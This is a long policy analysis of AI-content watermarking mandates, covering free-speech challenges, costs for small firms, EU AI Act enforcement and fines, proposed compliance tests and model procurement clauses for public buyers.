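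Disclosure mandates have fared best in court when they cover facts about a company's own product or operations. In the New York case, the judge said the result would have been different if X had also had to explain the reasons for its policies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, drew a similar distinction in the climate case. It reasoned that companies reporting their own emissions did not have to "assign moral significance" to them, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it found that climate-risk reports forced companies to make subjective judgements on a contested subject.

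A hidden mark fits the permitted side of this line fairly well. It identifies the system that made the content without calling the content false or harmful. It also leaves the user's message unchanged, unlike the disclaimers in the election cases. Hawaii's law required text throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any others on screen, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). A watermark that nobody can see or hear also wouldn't spoil satire, whereas a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", as another court said when it struck down a similar California law (quoted in AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*).

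It is unsettled whether such a mark is speech at all. An article in Lawfare describes a "no-speech position", held by several scholars, that AI output is not protected speech because no person is speaking when the model generates the words. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. Resolving this dispute would not settle the status of the mark, because a signed record stating "our system made this" could be a statement by the provider even if the generated picture were nobody's speech. A bare pattern that only software can read looks more like a serial number, so a state could more easily argue that requiring one regulates product design.

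If a court treated the mark as speech, the state would want to show that it was commercial speech. This could be difficult because the people who benefit most from a mark often buy nothing from the provider. The Ninth Circuit decided that reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions were too remote from a company's own operations and transactions to count as commercial speech. A state could reply that a mark concerns only what the provider's own system did. It could also cite the judge in the xAI case, who considered the interests of people who "rely on information produced by" a model, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

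The state would also need evidence that marks work. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that requiring companies to report their own emissions reduced those emissions by about 7% to 8%. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court rejected California's further claim that the law prevented misleading speech, because the record did not support it. A state defending marks as a way to stop people believing fakes would have to rely on experiments with mostly modest results. It could more easily show that marks let people trace content to the system that made it.

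These predictions could soon be out of date. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit and is asking for strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger nearly any disclosure law, though a lawyer who filed a brief against the company expects California to win. The climate ruling was also preliminary, and the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

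Under current case law, a requirement that providers embed a hidden factual mark has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, and certainly a better chance than a requirement that users put a large visible disclaimer on their political videos. The First Amendment binds only American governments, so this objection could defeat California's mandate but not the EU's.

### Costs for small firms and the risk of freezing a weak technique

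A watermark has to survive editing, leave the content looking or sounding the same, and carry enough information to be useful. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) calls these properties robustness, fidelity and capacity, and explains that improving one usually makes another worse. A law that requires watermarks to carry more information can therefore make them easier to destroy. A provider can avoid this by embedding a short identifier that points to a stored record, but then it has to maintain a database and protect the privacy of the people in it.

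Running a public detector adds another burden because it can help people remove watermarks. Someone who can query it freely can alter a marked picture slightly, check it again, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack" and recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. The EU Code nevertheless expects even small signatories to make their image detectors public.

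Large companies can spread the costs of compliance over far more customers. If testing watermarks and running a secure detector cost €50,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in €500,000, but only 0.001% for one that takes in €5 billion. A uniform duty could therefore give the largest companies an advantage over smaller competitors, even if nobody intended it to.

The cost falls sharply if a small firm can use someone else's mark and detector, as the EU allows, but a firm that runs an open-weight model may have neither. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring large model developers to supply both. The AI Act only encourages this, so the small-firm objection is partly about who the EU chose to give the duty to.

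Critics also worry that a law will freeze a technique before it is ready. Article 50(2) reduces this risk by naming no technique, but a technique can also become entrenched through use. Once many companies share a watermark and platforms have installed its detector, replacing it means persuading all of them to switch, and platforms still need the old detector for old content. If someone finds a way to forge the shared watermark, every company that uses it becomes vulnerable at once.

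Young and colleagues recommend that policymakers raise their expectations in step with methods that companies can deploy at scale. Microsoft has an interest in this advice, since it sells AI services and helped found C2PA, but the advice also fits the evidence on text. Young and colleagues concentrate on images, audio and video because marks in those media are more mature. They warn that text watermarks, which the EU nonetheless required, may produce too many errors in many situations.

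The requirement may have sped up progress, since OpenAI introduced textGrain only when the law applied. A company that has to deploy a weak method also has a reason to improve it. But teachers and employers may start relying on the results before the method improves. A legislator who wants to push the technology forward could reduce this risk by restricting who may use the detector and for what. The EU Code partly does this by letting signatories limit access to text detectors.

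### Only realistic pictures, sound and video

Excluding text from a mandate would remove most of the stigma objection and focus the duty on content that people treat as evidence of an event, where learning that AI was involved changes beliefs the most. California and India already exclude plain text.

This version would give up some benefits. A teacher would have no required watermark to look for in an essay, and a publisher could not use marks to estimate how much of the text it receives comes from AI. Some providers would still mark text voluntarily, as Google did before the law, but estimates based on those marks would miss text from providers that didn't.

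Limiting the duty further, to realistic images, would be difficult. A system would have to decide whether each picture could pass for a photograph, and it would make mistakes with detailed paintings or stylised portraits. Fábrega and colleagues report that Meta puts visible marks only on photorealistic images. That limit makes sense for visible marks because they spoil part of the picture. Hidden watermarks barely affect the user, so marking every image is simpler and avoids disputes about what counts as realistic. The best version of this design would therefore put hidden marks on all images, audio and video, and visible labels only on realistic fakes.

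### Only high-risk uses

A duty limited to uses such as election advertising or financial advice would not affect most honest users. ITIF favours such targeted laws over general labelling.

A provider usually can't know how someone will use a picture. Weber typed a short prompt and decided where to post the image after it was finished, so Google had no way of knowing that millions of people would take it for news. A provider could screen for risky prompts, such as those that name a politician, but a person could ask for "a bald man in handcuffs" and add the name in a caption. A duty that depends on use has to bind the deployer, so it relies on the honesty of the person who publishes the content.

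In the United States, this design may also be the hardest to defend in court. FIRE criticised general marking bills for not addressing a specific problem, but Hawaii's law addressed one and still failed in court. It singled out election content, which is the kind of speech that courts protect most strongly. The judge also thought Hawaii could have relied on counter-speech, public education and existing laws against defamation. A general duty on providers is less likely to face the same objection because it applies to generated content regardless of subject.

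High-risk uses are a sensible basis for visible labels and for penalties against people who cause harm, but not for hidden marks, because a provider has to add those before anyone knows how the content will be used.

### Only large providers

A size threshold would exempt the firms that find compliance hardest. If a few services produce most AI content, it would also preserve most of the mandate's benefit, especially for platforms that want to measure AI content in aggregate.

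California exempted smaller services, but SB 1000 removed the threshold after two months. That was too soon to show whether people who wanted to deceive others moved to those services or whether the exemption helped small firms.

In the 2025 survey of image generators, large companies were already marking their images, and small apps accounted for most of the systems without marks. This is a reason to doubt a size threshold for images, because it would exempt many of the providers whose behaviour a law could change most and bind those that least needed one. A threshold would do more for text, where OpenAI, a large provider, held back a watermark until the EU duty applied.

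A lighter duty for small firms would be better than a complete exemption. A small app could comply by preserving the mark from the model it uses and directing people to that developer's detector, without running its own tests. For this to work, the developers of widely used models, including open-weight ones, would have to supply marks and detectors that others could rely on. Someone could still remove the mark from an open-weight model at home, but the many websites that run such models with their original settings would mark their images by default, and a site could avoid this only by deliberately removing the mark.

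## Enforcement by inspection and penalties

EU law requires companies to mark the pictures their image generators produce. A picture without a watermark looks just like a picture with one, so few viewers will report a breach. Authorities have to look for breaches themselves and then prove that a mark is missing or too weak.

### Who investigates

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions such as systems that police forces provide. It also handles systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore handle a case about ChatGPT or Claude, while a Belgian authority would handle one about the three-person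 company in Ghent, whose app runs on another developer's image model.

This division leaves the hardest work to the national authorities. The AI Office supervises the large companies, most of which already marked their images before the law required it. National authorities would supervise most of the small apps in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark, and many countries were late in setting up those authorities.

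The deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found contact points for only eight of the 27 countries on the European Commission's list. On 17 June, about six weeks before the marking duty began, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, counted nine countries that had named both types of authority that the Act requires. Another 12 had made some progress, and six had named nobody. These figures slightly exaggerate the problem for marking, because one of the two types only oversees the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. But countries were still building their enforcement structures on 1 September, according to Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*

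The AI Office started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported that the office was recruiting more staff. Confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers are also available, according to OPI, the Greek copyright organisation.

### From suspicion to fine

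Suppose the Ghent company switches to an open-weight model to save money and forgets to add marks. A buyer visits a flat, finds a damp stain that was missing from the advert, and suspects that AI removed it. The case could go through six stages.

1. **Suspicion.** The buyer complains. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act may do so, as guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain, and an authority can also act on its own initiative. EU product law lets inspectors obtain samples under a false identity, so an inspector could open an ordinary account, upload some photographs and check the pictures that come back.
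2. **Documents.** The authority asks the company which marks it uses, who supplies them and how it tested them.
3. **Access.** The inspector can look for signed metadata with a public tool, but needs the right detector to look for a watermark. If the company says that it relies on another developer's watermark, the authority may need that developer's help as well.
4. **Finding.** The authority tells the company what it has found. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond.
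5. **Correction.** The authority orders the company to add working marks. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict the app or take it off the market.
6. **Penalty.** The authority may impose a fine under national law, or only a warning. It considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated.

Inspectors use a false identity in the first stage because a provider that recognised an inspector's account could strengthen its watermark only for that account. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated in a similar way, selling diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test was running.

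The AI Office enforces the rules in a similar way but has stronger powers. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also order the company to give access to its AI systems, explain how they work and keep any data that might be evidence. If a national authority suspects a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

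The AI Office has to send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The company can then offer commitments, such as a stronger watermark by a certain date, and the AI Office can make these binding and close the case. Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes, impose a fine, and charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores the order. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be nearly €7 million a day. The AI Office has to publish its decision, and the company can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice.

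The enforcement procedure may take a long time. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar one. The European Commission imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million on X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. An image app could launch, attract millions of users and close in less time.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

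For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. The July amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are too large for that category but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or assets of no more than €129 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum under the general rule | Maximum for a small firm or small mid-cap |
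|---|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | €15,000 | Does not apply | €15,000 |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €6 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | Does not apply |

A company with a turnover of €200 million and 2,000 employees could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. If it instead had 400 employees and assets of €100 million, it would count as a small mid-cap and the maximum would be €6 million.

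The EU treats a missing mark as much less serious than some other breaches. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned offering AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Jarovsky points out that the maximum fine for doing so is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Small mid-caps do not get the lower maximum for that offence.

### Penalties outside the EU

The other mandates rely on quite different sanctions.

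| | Who can act | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| California | The attorney general and lawyers for cities and counties, in court | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a new one |
| China | The internet regulator, with the telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension and penalties under other laws |
| South Korea | The science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct missing labels |
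| India | Courts and the government | A platform can lose its protection from liability for what users post |

California's rate comes from SB 942, the original 2024 law. One violation a day for a year would cost a company of any size $1.8 million. That is more than three times the annual revenue of the Ghent company in the earlier example, which the EU could fine at most €15,000. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be larger, and California's penalty would be negligible unless a court counted each unmarked image as a separate violation.

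South Korea's maximum fine is so low that a large company would hardly notice it. The order to correct the breach would matter more, and so would the publicity if a well-known company refused. China's labelling measures set no fines and refer to other laws instead, so a company can't find its maximum penalty in them. A company may worry more about suspension than fines, because its app earns nothing while it is offline.

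In India, the penalty is liability for what users post. Online platforms there are normally not liable for users' posts if they take reasonable care. A large social media company that knowingly lets users post unlabelled synthetic content fails that test and can lose the protection. If somebody then posts a fake video that defames a person, that person may be able to sue the platform as well as the user. For a platform with hundreds of millions of users, this could cost far more than a fine. But the platform pays only if somebody wins a case over unlawful content, so it risks little over a harmless unlabelled picture. The threat is also weaker against a stand-alone image generator, which hosts few posts.

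### Sanctions so far

China has done the most enforcement, although its published totals combine many types of breach. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI, which included preparing companies for the labelling rules. By June, it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that imitated people's voices or undressed them in pictures. After the rules took effect that September, it targeted unlabelled content. In February 2026, it reported penalising more than 13,000 accounts and removing over 540,000 items.

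These are the regulator's own figures. They show that China can act against large numbers of unlabelled posts, but they do not show how many image generators left out the hidden record or how many added it because of the campaign.

No EU authority appears to have announced a fine for missing marks by early December 2026, when the duty had applied to new systems for four months and to older ones for only a few days. No penalty under California's marking law has become public either, and South Korea's promised pause on fines is still running. Outside China, companies therefore have almost no experience for judging how likely a penalty is.

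### Why a large fine may deter little

A company deciding whether to break the law for profit will compare the gain with the expected penalty, as the two firms did in the earlier game.

A company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 million. Suppose it earns an extra €1 million a year by not marking its output, because it avoids the cost of marking and attracts customers who dislike marks. If it has a 1% chance each year of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is €300,000 a year, so the company is €700,000 better off on average if it breaks the law. A fine of only €3 million would deter it if the chance of paying were 50%, because the expected penalty would then be €1.5 million.

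The EU's high maximum fine therefore matters less than how often authorities check. If an authority is responsible for 5,000 apps and tests 50 a year at random, each app has a 1% chance of being tested that year. Authorities could test more image apps with little effort by using software that generates a few pictures with each app and checks them for metadata. They could start from the tool that Rijsbosch and colleagues published.

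Competitors could also report violations. A company that marks its images and loses customers to one that doesn't has a good reason to run its rival's images through a public checker and send the results to the authority. It can't do this with text unless it has access to the rival's detector.

Fines might not deter the smallest firms even if they were certain to be caught. If the Ghent company had to pay €50,000 a year for tests and a detector, as in the earlier example, it would save money by breaking the rule and paying the maximum fine of €15,000 every year. The order to correct the breach is a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose all its EU business if the authority took the app off the market. If the company could instead use a developer's mark for €2,000 a year, a 14% chance of the maximum fine would make compliance worthwhile. Cheap marks for small firms would therefore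 improve enforcement as well as fairness.

Real companies do not calculate this precisely. Many comply because they want to obey the law or protect their reputation, and some break the law because they have never heard of it. A letter from the authority may be enough to get the second group to comply.

### What an inspector can prove

It is fairly easy to prove that a system leaves no mark at all. If a file has no signed metadata and the company cannot supply a detector that finds a watermark in it, the company is in breach.

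It is much harder to prove that a mark is too weak. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and their critics have made about text watermarks by what it would take to settle each one. Some claims the public can test now, some require the provider's help, and some require institutions that do not yet exist. Applied to Claude, the sorting looks like this:

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who can obtain it |
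|---|---|---|
| Does the watermark add hidden characters to the text? | An inspection of the text, character by character | Anyone |
| Does it make answers worse? | Answers from the same model with and without the watermark | Anthropic, or outsiders with its help |
| How much editing does it survive? | Standard edits, run through Anthropic's own detector | Outsiders with access to the detector |
| Is it switched off for predictable text such as code? | The settings that Anthropic uses | Anthropic, or outsiders with its help |
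| Do its keys identify individual customers? | An independent audit of how Anthropic assigns keys | Nobody yet |

Anthropic's assurance about hidden characters was the only one that outsiders could check on Claude itself, and it held up. Outsiders can also answer some of the other questions about the general method by testing open-weight models, as Nemecek and colleagues did. But those tests don't show which settings a company uses in its own product, so a provider could cite good research on SynthID-Text while running a much weaker version of the watermark.

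The AI Office can obtain more information than the public can. It can order a company under investigation to provide access and explanations, so it could probably require the paired answers and settings that companies have not released voluntarily. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. But the law protects business secrets, and an investigation starts only when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. A customer who wants to know whether the watermark harms Claude's answers would have to wait for an investigation, which may never happen.

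### Five remedies

Nemecek and colleagues propose five changes that would let outsiders check these claims routinely.

- **Matched outputs.** Providers would publish answers generated with and without the watermark, and offer a detector that returns a score instead of a bare yes or no.
- **Disclosed configuration.** They would state which version of the watermark they use, how strong it is, and how much of their output they leave unmarked because it is too predictable.
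- **Accredited audits.** An approved auditor would examine how a company manages its keys and how often its detector is wrong. People whose writing the detector wrongly flagged would have somewhere to complain other than the company itself.
- **A shared protocol.** Everyone would test marks in the same way and report the results separately for each language and type of content.
- **Interoperable detection.** People could submit a text through one common interface and get comparable answers from each provider's detector.

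A provider could adopt the first two now at little cost, since it only has to run its model twice, once with the watermark off, and publish a few settings. The other three need an auditor, an agreed test and a coordinating body, which no single company can supply. The EU Code has started on the fifth by giving signatories until February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

The strongest objection is that openness helps attackers. The oracle attacks described earlier work faster against a detector that returns a score than against one that returns only yes or no. Nemecek and colleagues accept that access to scores might have to be limited to accredited parties. They see less danger in disclosing the configuration, because the most effective attacks, such as paraphrasing, do not depend on it. That seems right for text but is less clear for images, where somebody who knows how a watermark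 works may be able to design a more precise attack.

Fábrega and colleagues argue that independent assessment can be critical to ensuring that marking tools are effective and secure, and they suggest that governments could act to bring it about.

### How weak marks can pass

Without an agreed test, a company can choose a test that its watermark passes. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that this lets firms deploy weak watermarks while claiming to meet the law. Companies may be content with this, because announcing a watermark improves their reputation even if nobody can check it.

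They illustrated the problem with a small experiment. They used the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B to generate answers to five prompts, including requests for a product review and an email apologising for a late reply. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to paraphrase each answer and to summarise it in two or three sentences. The detector reported a watermark if a text scored above 0.52. Unmarked text normally scores about 0.5.

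The detector found the watermark in four of the five original answers and in none of the ten rewritten ones. Even the originals passed narrowly, with scores from 0.505 to 0.527, and one cleared the threshold by only 0.0001.

Five prompts are far too few to measure how well a watermark works. If a detector finds the mark in four texts out of five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The summaries were also very short, so they would have been hard to recognise as watermarked even if every word had come from the watermarked model. And the experiment did not measure how often a threshold of 0.52 flags unmarked text.

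It does support the argument about standards, though. A company could describe the same watermark as detectable in 80% of cases or in none, depending on whether it counted the originals or the rewritten versions, and Article 50(2) does not specify which figure an inspector should use.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday suggest a shared library of tests, independent auditors, and penalties for companies that fail or refuse to take part. Auditors would test each system before its release, at intervals afterwards and after any serious failure, and a public register would list the results. A company could keep its watermark settings secret by publishing only a hash of them. Because the hash would change if the settings did, an auditor could later use it to confirm that the company was still using the watermark that passed.

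To earn the top rating on a draft scorecard, a detector would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts and miss fewer than 1% of watermarked ones under defined conditions. An image watermark would have to remain detectable in at least 95% of cases after heavy JPEG compression, and a text watermark would have to survive translation into other languages and back.

The image targets look demanding but sensible. The text targets are far beyond current methods, since translation destroys the watermarks that providers use. If regulators required the top score, no chatbot could comply, and the law requires only what is technically feasible. The scorecard is therefore better for comparing watermarks than for deciding whether a provider complies.

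Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday acknowledge that their plan would slow AI development, particularly for small firms and open-source projects. But a shared test could save small firms money if it meant they didn't each have to design their own.

### A compliance test

An authority could turn the Act's general wording into a measurable test. The numbers below are only illustrations.

1. **Sample.** The inspector opens ordinary accounts and generates 1,000 items, covering the types of content and the languages that people use the system for.
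2. **False positives.** The inspector collects 10,000 similar items from before the system existed and runs the provider's detector on them. The detector's threshold is then set so that it flags no more than 1%.
3. **Transformations.** The inspector makes altered copies of the sample. For images, these are screenshots, compressed copies and crops. For text, they are versions with 10% and 25% of the words changed, and a paraphrase.
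4. **Detection rate.** The inspector runs the detector on the originals and on each set of copies, and records the share in which it finds the mark.
5. **Result.** The inspector compares each share with a minimum for that medium and that type of change.

The second step stops a company from achieving a perfect detection rate with a detector that flags everything. This step needs many items because false positives are rare. With 10,000 items, the inspector can measure a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

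The size of the first sample matters for the same reason. Suppose the detector must find the mark in at least 90% of screenshots. If it finds the mark in 930 of 1,000, the true rate is very likely between 91% and 95%, and the system passes. A company that tested only 20 screenshots and found the mark in 19 could advertise a rate of 95%, but the true rate might be as low as 75%.

Results need to be reported separately for each language because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations across 11 languages that found uneven detection. A watermark that works in English might pass overall even if it is rarely detectable in Finnish, and the law would then do little for a Finnish teacher or newspaper.

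The hardest decision is where to set the minimum detection rates for text. With a minimum of 75% for unedited 200-token passages, OpenAI's watermark would pass, at about 80%, but the simple SynthID-Text detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested would fail, at 39%. With a minimum of 50% after somebody changes a quarter of the words, OpenAI's watermark would fail too, at 17%, and so perhaps would every watermark that preserves the text's quality. An authority could avoid this by basing each minimum on the best method that companies already use at scale, and raising it as methods improve.

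It is unclear who would set these minimums. The European Commission is unlikely to impose common rules soon, since it has just found the Code adequate. The minimums could come from a technical standard or the next review of the Code. Until then, each national authority can design its own test, so the same app might pass in Belgium and fail in Italy.

A fixed test also encourages companies to prepare only for that test. An image watermark trained to withstand three listed transformations might disappear after a fourth. The authority could publish most of the transformations it uses, so that companies know what to aim for, but keep a few secret and replace those every year.

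Small firms would not need the full test. An authority could test a developer's mark once and accept the result for every app that uses it. The inspector in Ghent would then only have to download a few dozen pictures from the app and check that the mark was still in them.

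## Enforcement by procurement and access to markets

A city that buys an image generator for its tourist office can require in the contract that the pictures carry provenance marks, test the marks before it pays, and cancel if they stop working, all without waiting for an inspector. These terms bind only the company that signs the contract. Hosting sites, app stores and social networks can also set conditions for the companies and users that depend on them, and some governments now require them to do so.

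### How a public buyer can require marks

An agency can use its position as a customer at five points in a purchase:

- An **eligibility rule** decides who may bid. The city could consider only companies whose generators already mark their images.
- A **contract clause** turns marking into a promise that the city can enforce in court.
- An **acceptance test** lets the city check the marks before it pays.
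- An **audit right** lets it check again later, when the company may have changed its model.
- A **remedy** sets out what the company owes if the marks fail.

A short clause for an image generator might read as follows. The figures are only illustrations.

1. **Marks.** The Vendor shall put signed C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark in every image that the system generates for the Agency, or use marks that perform at least as well. The marks shall not contain personal information about the Agency's staff.
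2. **Durability.** The Vendor's detector shall find the watermark in at least 90% of images after a screenshot, after a crop that removes a quarter of the picture, and after ordinary compression.
3. **Detector.** The Vendor shall give the Agency and the public free access to the detector during the contract and for five years afterwards. The detector shall flag fewer than 1% of unmarked images.
4. **Acceptance.** The Agency shall pay only after the system passes the test in the annex.
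5. **Audit.** The Agency may repeat the test at any time through ordinary user accounts. The Vendor shall give 30 days' notice of changes to the model or the watermark.
6. **Remedy.** If the system fails, the Vendor shall repair it within 15 working days and mark any images that it delivered without marks. The Agency may withhold 20% of the monthly fee until the system passes, and may end the contract after a second failure within a year.

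The clause does not specify a brand of watermark because EU purchasing law generally stops public buyers from specifying one product without accepting equivalents. The vendor can repair old images because some systems, including SynthID, add the watermark after the image has been generated. The detector must keep working after the contract ends because the city's pictures will still be in circulation after the city changes suppliers.

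For the test in the annex, the city's staff would generate 300 images with prompts like those they use at work and download them in the usual way. All 300 must carry both marks. If one image in 100 were unmarked, the chance of all 300 passing would be about 5%.

The staff would then make a screenshot, a crop and a compressed copy of each image. For each type of change, the detector must find the watermark in at least 280 of the 300 copies. This 93% threshold is slightly above the promised 90% because a weak system can pass a small test by chance. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would reach 280 only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would do so about nine times in ten.

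Finally, the staff would run the detector on 1,000 old photographs from the city's archive and allow no more than three false alarms. A detector that flags 1% of unmarked pictures on average would pass only about once in 100 attempts.

In the EU, the AI Act already obliges the company to mark these images. The contract would still help because it can set a minimum detection rate, which the Act does not. The city could also withhold payment within weeks, probably long before a regulator reached a decision.

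### What governments ask for now

US federal guidance briefly required AI-generated content to be marked. In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued a memo on buying AI. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the memo required contracts for generative AI to ensure that outputs carried markers identifying them as AI-generated. *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* describes a narrower requirement, which covered audio, images and video that people could not readily identify as AI-generated and could be met with a watermark, among other ways.

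Few contracts can have contained this requirement. The memo, whose text is in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), set earlier dates for AI that affects people's rights or safety, but it covered other purchases only if the agency invited bids from about 23 March 2025. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) rescinded the memo 11 days later.

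The replacement focuses on competition, privacy and control of government data. It also directs agencies to consider whether contractors should disclose their use of AI, but this disclosure would cover how contractors work rather than what their files contain. The OECD's summary of the main contract terms does not mention marking.

OMB issued another memo on buying AI in December 2025. A former federal technology executive said it was about requiring "truth, provenance, and accountability" (Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025)), but that description doesn't show that vendors have to mark their output. None of these accounts identifies a current federal rule requiring marks, although an agency can still ask for them in its own contracts.

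In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress told the Defense Department to teach its public affairs and media staff about digital content provenance, according to CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*. The act also set up a pilot to assess whether adopting the industry's open technical standards was feasible and advisable, according to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023). The pilot concerned authenticating some of the department's own media and put no duty on AI companies. It resembles ITIF's proposal that governments start by vouching for what they publish. A later bill in Congress would have required the department's public affairs chief to give briefings on the training and the pilot.

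California has gone a little further. In *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom called public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The order asked officials to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts, covering illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. A separate item gave the state's technology department 120 days to issue best-practice guidance on how agencies should watermark AI-generated or significantly manipulated images and video. State customers may therefore want a watermark, but the order does not require vendors to supply one.

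Binding purchasing rules on marking are also hard to find elsewhere. The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI are voluntary and focus on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight. Australia's 2025 technical standard for government AI includes watermarking, but it is addressed to agencies, so it binds a vendor only if an agency writes the requirement into a contract.

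### A purchasing rule compared with a law

Governments can introduce purchasing rules quickly. Newsom needed only his own signature, while California's marking law took effect nearly two years after it was signed in 2024. But purchasing rules can be removed just as quickly. OMB's requirement for marks lasted about six months. A White House order of January 2025 told officials to identify security practices to require for government software purchases, and by June a new administration had removed a requirement on software developers, as Alger (2025) reported. A company that expects the next administration to drop a rule has less reason to redesign its product.

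Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) contrasts Newsom's order, which works through contracts, with legal obligations that apply to everyone. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. At the federal level, OMB's memos instruct agencies, not companies. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* concludes that the government would have to change its acquisition regulations to make such directives binding on contractors.

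In the United States, a purchasing rule is easier to defend against a compelled-speech claim than a general mandate. A company that objects to the mark can decline the contract, and the images it makes for an agency are the agency's own publications. This advantage shrinks if the government also requires the vendor to mark images for all its other customers. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups that received AIDS funding to adopt an official policy against prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the work the government was funding. EU purchasing law has a similar limit, since contract conditions must be linked to what the public body is buying.

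When public agencies require watermarked images, the effect on other customers depends on whether vendors build one product for everyone. Suppose a vendor earns a profit of €2 million a year from public agencies and would lose €400,000 a year if it marked every customer's images, because some private customers would leave. If it can offer only one version, it will mark all images to keep the agencies. If it can run a separate government version for €100,000 a year, it will do that instead, and private customers will still get unmarked images.

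Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, while OpenAI turned its watermark on by default only in the EU. A company that can already switch its watermark on for particular customers can satisfy a public buyer at almost no cost, without changing anything for anyone else.

### What happened with green buildings and accessible software

Purchasing rules have changed private markets before. In *Government green procurement spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet environmental standards with similar cities that had no such rule. In the cities with the rule, private developers also more often adopted LEED, the leading American green building standard, and local suppliers invested more in the expertise it requires.

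The rule worked partly because it solved a coordination problem. Architects had little reason to learn the standard until developers wanted such buildings, and developers had little reason to order them until architects knew how to design them. Public contracts gave both groups a reason to start. Similarly, a small image app that paid for a watermark to win a city contract might then use it for all its customers, since doing so would cost little more. Large AI developers already know how to watermark but hold back for fear of losing private customers, and a city contract doesn't remove that fear. Owners of green buildings can also advertise them as green to tenants, whereas some AI users would pay to avoid a watermark.

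Accessibility rules show why procurement requirements need checking. Since 2001, US federal agencies have had to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, with some exceptions. Vendors usually report their products' accessibility themselves, on a standard form. In 2023 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, reported that less than 30% of the agencies' most viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard. Agencies made many of these themselves, so the figure doesn't measure vendors alone. A vendor's statement that it marks its images also needs checking, so the model clause makes payment depend on a test.

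### Services that never bid

Procurement rules give governments no leverage over companies that don't want public customers. Most of the image generators in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark were small apps and free demos, and few of them are likely to compete for government contracts. Developers of open-weight models may have no dealings with the agencies that use their models, because an agency can download a model without a contract. If an agency hires a contractor to run the model, it can require the contractor to add marks, but everyone else can still run the model without them.

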